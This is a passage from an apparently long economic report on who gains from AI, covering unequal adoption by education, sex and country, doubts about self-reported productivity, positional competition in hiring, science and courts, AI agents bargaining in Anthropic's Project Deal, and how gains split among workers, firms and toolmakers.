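An experiment can give everyone the same tool, but elsewhere people or their employers decide whether they use AI. A tool that narrows the gap among its users can therefore widen the gap across society. Suppose workers without a degree produce 100 units a week and graduates produce 150. AI adds 30 units for workers without a degree who use it and 20 for graduates who do, but only 20 per cent of workers without a degree use it, compared with 60 per cent of graduates. The gap in average output shrinks from 50 units to 40 among users but grows to 56 across all workers.

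| Average output | No degree | Graduates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| AI users only | 130 | 170 | 40 |
| All workers, including non-users | 106 | 162 | 56 |

Among users, the difference between graduates and workers without a degree falls from 50 to 40. Across all workers, it rises to 56, and the ratio also rises slightly. A user without a degree gains one and a half times as much as a user with one, so the difference across all workers shrinks only if the rate of use among workers without a degree is more than two-thirds of the graduates' rate.

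In the Argentine experiment, the less educated also gained about one and a half times as much as the more educated. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 30 per cent of high-school graduates in the United States used AI for work at least once a month, compared with 74 per cent of workers with a graduate degree. If American users gained in the same proportion as the Argentines, AI would be widening the gap between these groups, because the high-school graduates are only about two-fifths as likely to use it. But many high-school graduates work in jobs with few written problems to diagnose, so getting them all to use a chatbot wouldn't bring them the gains seen in Argentina.

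### Use and time saved at work

Lazer and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults online between June and August 2026, including 20,275 workers. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week.

| Group of workers | Say AI saves them at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High-school graduates | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
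| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Men | 38% |
| Women | 27% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 25% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 39% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 28% |

Most of the education gap arises because people with graduate degrees are more likely to use AI than high-school graduates are. Dividing these figures by the rates of use shows that about 80 per cent of users with a graduate degree save an hour or more, compared with about 67 per cent of users who are high-school graduates. If high-school graduates used AI at the same rate as people with graduate degrees, and 67 per cent of those users still saved an hour or more, the gap would shrink from 39 percentage points to about 10. That is a best case, because people who don't use AI now may have less to use it for.

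Half of the hours saved with AI go to 8 per cent of workers. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour by the worker's household income, the top 10 per cent received 68 per cent of the value. The second figure is higher partly because an hour saved by a surgeon counts for more under this method than an hour saved by a cleaner.

A nationally representative survey of more than 17,000 workers also found that AI users tend to be better off, which matters because people who answer online surveys may use AI more than others do. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) defines a quality job as one with fair pay, a safe and respectful workplace, room to grow, a voice in decisions and a sustainable schedule. It found that 52 per cent of workers who use AI at least weekly have such a job, compared with 32 per cent of those who never use it. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant,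 2026) reports from the same study that 28 per cent of employees use AI at least weekly and 54 per cent have not used it at work. Since 41 per cent of all workers have quality jobs, these figures imply that roughly 36 per cent of people in quality jobs use AI weekly, compared with 23 per cent of other workers.

Good jobs may involve more desk work and give people more freedom to try new tools, so the comparison doesn't show that AI makes jobs better. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026), Gallup's own article on the study, describes AI users as more likely to hold quality jobs already.

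Occupation explains only part of who uses AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) showed workers the ten main tasks of their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. In most occupations and for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers used it. Researchers often predict AI's effects by scoring how much of an occupation's work AI could do, but these scores explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in use between occupations, depending on the score.

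Clerical workers used AI less than expected from the scores, and people with a lot of autonomy used it more. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have modest technology skills and face rules on compliance and data privacy. People who run their own working day face fewer barriers and have more reason to increase their output. Some workers therefore have more freedom to try AI than others. Dolan (2026), in *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job*, also stresses personal willingness to learn the technology.

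### Sex, age and country

Men use AI more than women do in every source here that compares the two. According to Census figures cited by AEI, 62 per cent of American men and 53 per cent of women have used it. Imas reports that Danish women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use ChatGPT for work.

A study of 595 Norwegian business students, also described by Imas, suggests why equal access might not close this gap. Men were 25 per cent more likely to be heavy users, and the gap was widest among the highest-performing women. Women were more likely to see AI use as cheating and less likely to persist when the first answer was poor. Once the researchers accounted for these differences in attitude, the gap disappeared. If that explanation is right, clear rules about what counts as cheating might narrow the gap more than offering more free accounts would.

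Women who use AI also tend to delegate less to it than men do. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, the share of sessions in which users handed over a task with little further input was about seven percentage points lower for women than for men, even after allowing for occupation. Women spent more time working back and forth with the chatbot. The learning experiments suggest this habit could leave them with more skill, though women made up only 12 per cent of the survey sample.

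Young adults used AI the most in the study of household browsing, but workers aged 25 to 44 most often report that it saves them time. Many people under 25 work in shops and restaurants, which may be why fewer of them report savings. Only 20 per cent of workers in hospitality or service told Lazer and colleagues that AI saved them an hour a week, compared with 74 per cent in information and technology. Danish workers who took up ChatGPT had also been earning more than other workers before it existed.

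The gap in AI use between countries is growing by at least one measure. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 20 countries with the heaviest use of Claude per person accounted for 48 per cent of use adjusted for population, up from 45 per cent in its previous report. Within the United States, however, the share of the top five states fell from 30 to 24 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years. These figures cover only one company's products, and people in poorer countries may favour a rival's.

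AI may be able to do a larger share of workers' tasks in poorer countries. In Anthropic's survey, respondents outside high-income countries estimated that share at about ten percentage points higher than respondents in high-income countries did. The difference could mean larger savings for workers who use AI or a greater risk that it replaces them.

### Access, frequency and skill

People can fall behind in getting AI tools, in using them often and in using them well. Chen and Stratton's study of engineers found that only about half had begun using AI coding tools 18 months after their firms bought them. When Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant to one of its own divisions, Imas writes, use jumped and then collapsed because employees had no protected time to learn and experiment. Use recovered only after managers changed their approach.

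Managers often decide who gets that time. In a survey by the Boston Consulting Group, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers, and only 36 per cent of workers felt properly trained. Where leaders supported AI, 82 per cent of employees used it regularly, compared with 41 per cent where they didn't. Only a quarter of front-line employees had such support. Imas warns that supportive leaders are probably not spread at random, because firms whose work suits AI have more reason to encourage it.

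Lazer and colleagues found that 83 per cent of users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 per cent of users without it. Training may not explain the difference, because employers may well train the people who have the most to gain from AI in their jobs.

Regular users also differ in how much they use AI. According to OpenAI, the typical "power user" uses seven times as much "thinking power", and therefore computing power, as the typical user. Power users also apply advanced features to a wider range of tasks. The ratio doesn't measure how valuable the answers are, since using a model to deliberate at length over a dinner menu also counts toward it.

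Anthropic found a rough link between an occupation's pay and the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, used in work conversations matched to its tasks. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations matched to their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations matched to their tasks used about a twentieth as many.

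The matching is also unreliable. Bick and colleagues point out that the software sorting conversations usually can't see the user's occupation. The software assigned more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations to the task of editing written materials, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. It can classify a lawyer polishing a contract as an editor. Figures on which occupations use AI most may therefore partly reflect how the software labels ordinary writing.

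People may get better at using AI with practice, which could help those who started early stay ahead. After Anthropic accounted for the task, the model and the country, long-standing Claude users succeeded about four percentage points more often than newer users, though Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded. The long-standing users also revised their work with Claude more often instead of just handing it over. In Anand and Idan's experiment, students who were better at questioning a chatbot learned more from it.

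Imas describes two possible outcomes. In "catch-up", cheaper tools and better training lead the people who gain most from AI in experiments to start using it, and gaps begin to narrow outside the laboratory too. In "lock-in", the people already ahead use AI first, improve fastest and stay ahead. Current adoption looks more like lock-in, but an Anthropic survey of 81,000 Claude users, described by AEI, gives some support to catch-up. Both low-wage workers and high earners reported especially large gains, often because AI let them do tasks they couldn't do before. But the survey covered only people who already used Claude, and most low-wage workers don't regularly use AI at work.

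### Free and paid access

Free versions let people start using AI tools without paying, but heavy use still costs money because every answer takes computing power that someone has to pay for. Paying users of Anthropic's Claude could choose among all its classes of model, and in February 2026 about half of their use went to Opus, the strongest class at the time. They chose Opus more often for tasks that command higher wages.

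Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that people with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free versions. People who paid for their own subscriptions fell in between. A paid subscription may lead people to use AI more, but employers also buy subscriptions for staff who already need them.

How much a free user loses depends on the task. A free chatbot may draft a complaint to a landlord well, while an agent that spends hours building and testing a program needs far more computing power. As prices fall, free versions can offer what only subscribers could get before, so free users may be months behind paying users rather than shut out. In poor countries, the best plans remain far too expensive. Imas cites a calculation that a ChatGPT Pro subscription, presumably for a year, costs 38.6 months of income in low-income countries.

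Meta's proposal to auction extra computing power would add a different kind of inequality. Suppose a nurse and a property investor both want another hour of an agent's time. It would save the nurse a weekend of work on an appeal over her child's school place, but she can spare only $20. The investor expects to earn $60 from the hour and bids $50. The investor wins, even if the nurse would bid far more than the investor if their incomes were equal. An auction gives computing power to whoever will pay most, which is efficient in the Kaldor–Hicks sense, but bids reflect how much money people have as well as how much they need the help.

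The nurse could still finish her appeal if Meta's free version includes enough computing power and its agent is good enough. The auction would matter only for unusually demanding work if the free allowance were generous. With a small allowance, people with little money could chat with an agent but not give it a long job.

### What self-reported gains are worth

Most of the figures on who benefits are self-reported. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, though the tools they used are now long out of date. In METR's follow-up, returning developers seemed to have become faster with AI. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 per cent less time with it, with an uncertainty range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

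Those estimates probably miss much of the benefit, partly because some developers refused to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others from taking part. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was busy, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken.

Developers' expectations were still informative. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI saved about 6 per cent of time overall, but 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving. People may therefore be better at judging which tasks AI helps with more than at judging how much it helps. A developer who says AI triples her speed on tests and barely affects her design work could be wrong about the tripling but right that AI helps more with tests.

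METR's most recent assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on more than people's impressions to examine how quickly the company's models were improving. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AI therefore seems to speed up some expert work a great deal, but people who build AI models for a living are very different from typical users.

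Surveys differ on whether reported gains are rising. The median technical worker in METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. But InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year. The two surveys asked different people different questions. Developers may also forget how long a job took before AI and stop noticing the time they save.

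Very large claims deserve particular doubt. Seven people in METR's survey gave answers implying that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable on at least two measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. However, some named more than their entire estimated pay, and METR considers the evidence weak.

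Surveys that ask narrower questions find more modest benefits. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 workers in July about ten tasks. Workers reported saving time in 37 per cent of cases when AI helped with part of a task, and in 53 per cent when it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, in some cases perhaps because people did a more thorough job. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in mental effort.

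Surveys of users leave out people who tried AI and gave up. In Anthropic's survey, 86 per cent of respondents said AI made them faster and 68 per cent said they learned more with it, but the company had excluded infrequent users. People are also poor judges of how much they have learned, as the Turkish pupils showed. Lazer and colleagues, who surveyed workers in general, found that 51 per cent of regular users thought AI was making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10 per cent of other workers. Users have more experience of the tools, but people who expect little from AI also have less reason to use it.

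Mistaken estimates matter little for comparing groups if everyone exaggerates equally. But if men overstate their time savings more than women do, part of the gap between 38 and 27 per cent reflects confidence rather than hours saved. People can report more accurately whether they use AI at all, so the evidence that better-off people use it more is stronger than the evidence on how much they gain. The household-browsing study and the Danish pay records don't rely on memory, but neither can show how long a particular report took to write.

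Even when workers report accurately that AI saves them time, they may not get that time off. Among workers who told Lazer and colleagues that almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66 per cent said their employer had expected more work since AI became available, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people used it. Many workers also don't expect to get much of the benefit. In a poll for the progressive policy group Groundwork Collaborative (*AI at Work*, 2026), 51 per cent said widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6 per cent said most or all of the benefits would go to workers.

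## When one person's gain is another's loss

A baker who uses AI to develop a new recipe may sell bread that nobody would otherwise have bought. A job applicant who uses it to write a better application may get the job, but then another applicant won't. Job applicants are in positional competition, a contest for a fixed prize in which one side's improvement harms the other.

Studies that compare people with and without AI can make a gain at other people's expense look like a gain for everyone. Suppose ten equally good people apply for one job and five of them have an AI tool. A researcher might find that those five are twice as likely to get the job as the other five. But if all ten had the tool, each would have a one in ten chance, the same as if none did. They would gain only if the tool saved them time or helped the employer choose better.

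Most real cases are a mixture. The baker, for example, may also take customers from the shop next door. To find out whether AI is positive-sum in a market, researchers have to measure what happens to everyone in it, including the people who don't use AI.

### New sales or someone else's

The strongest evidence that AI can enlarge a market comes from small online sellers in China. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a leading e-commerce platform that built AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024 the software could create product images, videos and titles. In July the platform added daily performance reports, suggestions for products and suppliers, and help with customer service. Any seller could use the tools free for a month and then for 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

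The researchers focused on firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. They matched firms that adopted the tools with similar firms that didn't, and compared how their sales changed. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 per cent, mainly because the number of orders rose by 47.0 per cent. The smallest firms had the largest proportional gains.

As with the Danish pay records, the result depends on how the two groups would have changed without AI. Nordqvist (2026) gives the same caution in *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers*. To address this problem, Barwick and colleagues also used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in adoption caused by something unrelated to a firm's own prospects, and it confirmed their results.

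Even perfectly matched firms may compete for the same customers. Suppose two shops each sell 100 items a month. One adopts AI and its sales rise to 120.5, while the other loses those customers and falls to 79.5. The first shop now sells 51.6 per cent more than its match, but together they still sell 200 items.

To test for this, Barwick and colleagues looked at whole product categories. They expected AI to help most where sellers found demand hard to predict and shoppers had trouble finding suitable products. In those categories, existing firms sold more, new firms entered and more new products appeared. If adopters had only been taking sales from competitors, total sales there should have grown no faster than elsewhere. A shopper who can't tell whether a coat will fit may not buy one, so a better description can produce a sale without taking one from another seller.

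The extra money shoppers spent may have come out of their spending in other categories, on rival platforms or in ordinary shops, and a comparison of categories on one platform can't rule that out. China's online sales of goods grew by only 5.7 per cent in the first four months of 2026, according to 财经杂志's *AI全面入局618* (2026), so sellers in general can't have been growing by half. The magazine describes leading brands using AI to extend their lead during the June shopping festival while small merchants struggled to attract visitors. Its account rests on interviews and a few companies' figures, so it is weaker evidence than the platform's complete records. But those records end in July 2025, and early adopters may have had an advantage that faded as rivals caught up.

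Randomised experiments found smaller effects. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) tested seven uses of AI in online retail, and sales rose by 0 to 16.3 per cent. Columbia Business School reports that in two of the experiments, inexperienced shoppers bought up to 8 per cent more while experienced ones bought no more. That supports the idea that AI creates sales by supplying missing information. The smaller effects don't conflict with the Chinese sellers' results, because each experiment tested a single use of AI, whereas those sellers got a whole set of tools.

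The small sellers could benefit because the platform had paid to develop the models and had data from every shop. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) warns that without such an arrangement, AI could widen the differences between firms if larger ones adopt it earlier and fit it into their work better. But sellers who rely on the platform's tools depend on its owner, who sets the fee and controls the data. Wu observes in *Empowering Merchant Product Introduction* that a platform offering merchants AI market information can take a larger commission from the extra sales.

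Suppose a shop sells 20,000 yuan of goods a month and keeps 10 per cent, or 2,000 yuan. If AI raises its sales by 51.6 per cent, it keeps 3,032 yuan, or 2,933 after the monthly fee. If the platform then takes another 5 per cent of all sales, the shop is left with 1,417 yuan, less than it made before AI. If it cancelled the tools, it would still owe the higher commission and would have to compete with shops that kept them.

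### When everyone can write a good application

A job application helps the employer only if it shows who would do the job well. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can provide that information. Suppose a skilled programmer can read a job advert and explain in 15 minutes how she would do the work, while a weak one needs two hours. If each would spend up to an hour to improve their chance of being chosen, only the skilled programmer will write the explanation. The employer can then pick her without having seen her code. Once a chatbot can write both explanations in a minute, both programmers will send one, and the employer can no longer tell from this who is skilled.

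In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found this happening on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for one-off jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They had a language model rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and used click records to measure how long workers spent on each proposal. Before chatbots became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who wrote better-tailored proposals were also more likely to complete the job.

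Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less effort. Noy and Zhang's writing experiment showed the same loss of information, because people's grades without ChatGPT were a poor guide to their grades with it. Helping weak writers catch up is useful to a customer who needs a press release, but it doesn't help an employer tell applicants apart.

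To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before chatbots and then removed the information in the proposals.

| Outcome | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Share of posted jobs that lead to a hire | −1.5% |
| Workers' total benefit | −4% |
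| Employers' total benefit | Up by less than 1% |
| Combined benefit | −1% |

The most able workers lose because employers can't recognise them. Reviews and other visible facts about a worker explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Employers therefore rely more on price when they hire, and able workers tend to ask for higher pay, perhaps because they have better uses for their time. Employers end up about as well off as before, because they pay less but get weaker workers.

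In this simulation AI is slightly negative-sum, although the least able workers gain. The simulation leaves out any improvement in the programming itself, which could easily outweigh a 1 per cent loss. Employers may also find substitutes for written proposals, such as short paid tests. But if they turn to recommendations and long work records, able newcomers will suffer most, because a good proposal was one of the few ways they could prove themselves.

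### More papers for the same readers

Researchers post papers on the website arXiv without waiting for a journal to accept them. They submitted 40,363 papers in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and these submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for staff and moderators to handle. On 1 October the site limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that practical limits used to restrict how fast anyone could write papers, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded them. AI has removed those limits, and the new rule is a stopgap while the site works out a better one.

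Many of the extra papers may contain useful results, but they compete for the time of moderators and readers, which hasn't doubled. Researchers also compete for jobs. If universities count papers, someone who goes from two papers a year to four still ranks behind someone who goes from three to six. Cutting back alone would hurt either one's chances of getting a job, so a limit on everyone can help where individual restraint doesn't.

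Such a limit also stops people who have a third good result from submitting it. Avasthi (2026) objects that the rule ties the pace of science to how much volunteers can read, and points out that even rejected papers count towards the total. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that large collaborations can avoid the limit by taking turns, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, but a researcher who works alone cannot.

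### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg uses the courts as an example of why AI should be widely distributed. He imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and can win even when they are in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

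A standard economic model of contests supports part of this. Suppose a tenant and a landlord are fighting over $16,000. Each side's effective effort is the amount it spends multiplied by the quality of its lawyer and the strength of its case. The tenant's chance of winning is her share of the total:

tenant's chance = tenant's effective effort ÷ (tenant's + landlord's effective effort)

Each side keeps spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. The table shows the result.

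| | Landlord's lawyer is three times as good | Lawyers are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Both cases are equally strong | Tenant wins 25% of the time; each side spends $3,000 | Tenant wins 50%; each spends $4,000 |
| Tenant's case is three times as strong | Tenant wins 50%; each spends $4,000 | Tenant wins 75%; each spends $3,000 |

When the tenant has a much stronger case, giving both sides equally good lawyers has the effect Zuckerberg predicts. She wins more often, and both sides spend less because the landlord has less to gain by fighting. When the cases are equally strong, equally good lawyers still help the tenant, but the contest is closer and both sides spend more.

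If the lawyers were equally good to begin with and both became ten times better, the model predicts that nothing would change except that the court would receive more or better arguments. Each side would still spend the same amount. The model may understate the benefits, since better arguments could help judges reach the right decision, and two excellent lawyers who agreed on the likely verdict could settle early.

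The tenant also needs enough money to run her AI lawyer. Suppose both sides have the same AI and equally strong cases, but she can afford only $1,000 of computing power. The landlord does best by spending $3,000, which gives him a 75 per cent chance of winning, the same as when his lawyer was three times as good as hers. Meta's plan to auction extra computing power could produce this outcome unless the free version is good enough to conduct a whole case.

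Cheap legal help can also get people better settlements. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains that the side with higher legal costs may have to accept a smaller settlement. If the tenant has an even chance of winning $16,000 and a trial would cost her $4,000, she is better off accepting any offer above $4,000. If AI cuts her costs to $1,000, she can hold out for $7,000.

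More people in the United States are now suing without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that their share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, rose from 11.33 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 per cent afterwards. The average number of such cases per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while cases with lawyers fell by only 3.2 per cent, so many of these people might not otherwise have sued. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) used prisoners, who presumably have less access to chatbots, as a comparison group. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners.

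There is no sign yet that AI helps people without lawyers win their cases. Cohen-Sasson used features such as vocabulary and unusually even sentence lengths to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to write. These complaints cited more law than others from people without lawyers, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. Plaintiffs won few cases of either kind, and the difference in win rates could easily be due to chance.

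These figures don't show that AI made anyone's case worse. AI may have led people to file weak cases they would once have dropped, and many recent cases are still undecided. If more people sue and the win rate stays the same, more people win. But every additional case takes up the time of a judge and a defendant. The growth doesn't seem to come mainly from the poorest plaintiffs, because the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent.

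People without lawyers may also get less from the same AI. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that tests of legal AI usually start from a well-formed legal question. A tenant first has to work out which facts matter and what to ask, while a landlord's lawyer already knows. Models that improve only on such tests could widen the gap. AI sometimes invents or overstates legal authorities, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI's legal writing.

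The best human lawyers have not become cheaper. The largest American law firms' revenue rose by 13 per cent in 2025, although their billable hours hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, suggest that AI could add to such price rises by making cheaper firms more competitive. Suppose a top firm spends $200 on each hour of work and has ten clients who will pay up to $600 an hour and five who will pay up to $1,000. It makes the most profit by charging $600 and keeping all 15. If seven of the $600 clients move to a rival that uses AI, the firm makes more by charging $1,000 and keeping only the five who will pay it. Zhang and colleagues add that much of the shift of work between firms began before generative AI. But their model shows how AI could make ordinary legal help cheaper while raising the price rich litigants pay for an advantage.

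### When AI agents bargain for people

A sale can benefit both sides, but the price determines how they share the benefit. Suppose a bicycle is worth $30 to its owner and $80 to a buyer. Selling it creates $50 of value at any price between the two. At $38 the seller gets $8 of that and the buyer $42, while at $65 the seller gets $35 and the buyer $15.

A broken bicycle fetched $38 from one AI agent and $65 from another in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). The company gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the bargaining without asking the employees to approve anything. In the one market where people carried out the deals, the agents made 186, worth just over $4,000. Earlier economic research on negotiating agents had mostly used imaginary goods.

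Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Items averaged about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly an eighth of the price.

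Opus users also made about two more deals each than Haiku users. Those extra deals might have created value by matching more people with things they wanted, or Opus might have closed them before a Haiku agent could. The price differences are easier to interpret, because every extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for Opus users. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that people will abandon agents that serve them badly, since they can't reject an agent over a loss they don't notice.

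The participants were colleagues trading cheap belongings, and some wanted their agents to be generous. Companies bargaining with strangers over rent or insurance would have more reason to exploit a weaker agent. Better instructions may not protect people from this. Participants who told their agents to bargain hard did no better on price after Anthropic adjusted for their higher initial asking prices. A better model did help, so anyone who expected to keep trading with Haiku users would have good reason to pay for Opus. But that price advantage would disappear if everyone paid for Opus.

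## Who keeps the gains: workers, firms and AI companies

The electrician in the earlier example wires 15 rooms a week instead of 10, but earns 10 per cent less when the price of a room falls from $100 to $60. Her customers gain more than she loses. They save $400 on the ten rooms they would have paid for anyway. They also have five more rooms wired, each worth between $60 and $100 to them. If those rooms are worth $80 each on average, the customers gain another $100.

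If she works for a firm, the money can go to the firm and the toolmaker instead. Suppose the firm still pays her $700 a week, the price falls only to $80, and the toolmaker charges the firm $150 a week. The firm's weekly sales rise from $1,000 to $1,200, and it keeps $350 after paying her and the toolmaker, up from $300.

| Weekly change | Self-employed, price falls to $60 | Employed, price falls to $80 |
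|---|---|---|
| Customers | +$500 | +$250 |
| Electrician | −$100 | $0 |
| Her employer | none | +$50 |
| Toolmaker | $0 | +$150 |
| Total | +$400 | +$450 |

Both changes are positive-sum, but the electrician gains from neither. How much each party gets depends largely on how easily the others could replace it.

### Easy tasks and expert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers transformed over the same decades. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Software took over much of the work in both jobs, with opposite results.

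| 1980 to 2018 | Number of workers | Average hourly pay, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million → 1.11 million (−31%) | $13.07 → $18.17 (+39%) |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million → 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 → $12.43 (−13%) |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the kind of work that remained. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks and kept the problems that take training to solve. Fewer people were qualified for the job, and those who were could earn more. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that required the most knowledge and were left with counting, weighing and shelving. Almost anyone can do that work, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

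Their model ranks tasks by the expertise they need, from 0 to 1. A worker can do only tasks up to their own level, and must do every task in the job that a machine can't. If machines can do every task up to 0.5, a job whose hardest task is at 0.8 still needs someone with that much expertise, and that person now produces more because machines handle the simpler tasks. A job whose hardest task is at 0.4 no longer needs any expertise, and its pay drops to the level of other unskilled work. In this model, automation always raises total output but always leaves some workers worse off.

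Autor and Thompson tested the idea by comparing official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field, such as masonry or ornithology. Pay tended to rise relative to other occupations, and employment tended to fall, where simple tasks disappeared. The reverse happened where expert tasks disappeared. The pattern also held when they predicted each job's change in tasks from the routine tasks it contained in 1977, so it is less likely that changes in pay caused the changes in tasks.

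The averages describe occupations, not individual workers. If the least skilled bookkeepers left, average pay would have risen even without raises for those who stayed. Autor and Thompson also accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk could do much more, so firms needed fewer.

It is also unclear which occupation did better. If hours per worker stayed the same, total pay for accounting clerks fell by about 5 per cent, while total pay for inventory clerks rose to about 2.4 times its old level. Lower wages hurt established inventory clerks, but the job opened to people who could not have done it before.

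Thompson told MIT Sloan in *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* that a firm can gradually cut jobs in a better-paid occupation by not replacing people who leave. Existing staff then keep their jobs, but people the firm would otherwise have hired lose out.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

American payroll records since 2022 fit that description. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest:

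1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 per cent below what it would be had it kept pace with their employment in other jobs. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay was unaffected.

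Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI competes mainly with codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, and that beginners have little else to offer. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. The declines were largest in occupations where people handed tasks to Claude rather than working on them with it.

But the exposed occupations differ from the others in more than their exposure to AI. Many employ graduates, allow remote work or were hurt by higher interest rates. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for these differences.

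| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points | Range consistent with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and the rest could be chance. But AI could still have contributed to the gap. If AI replaces book learning, it will mostly affect jobs that require degrees, so controlling for education will also remove part of AI's effect.

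Exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a 2026 summary of the research, attributes much of that difference to education, health care and public administration.

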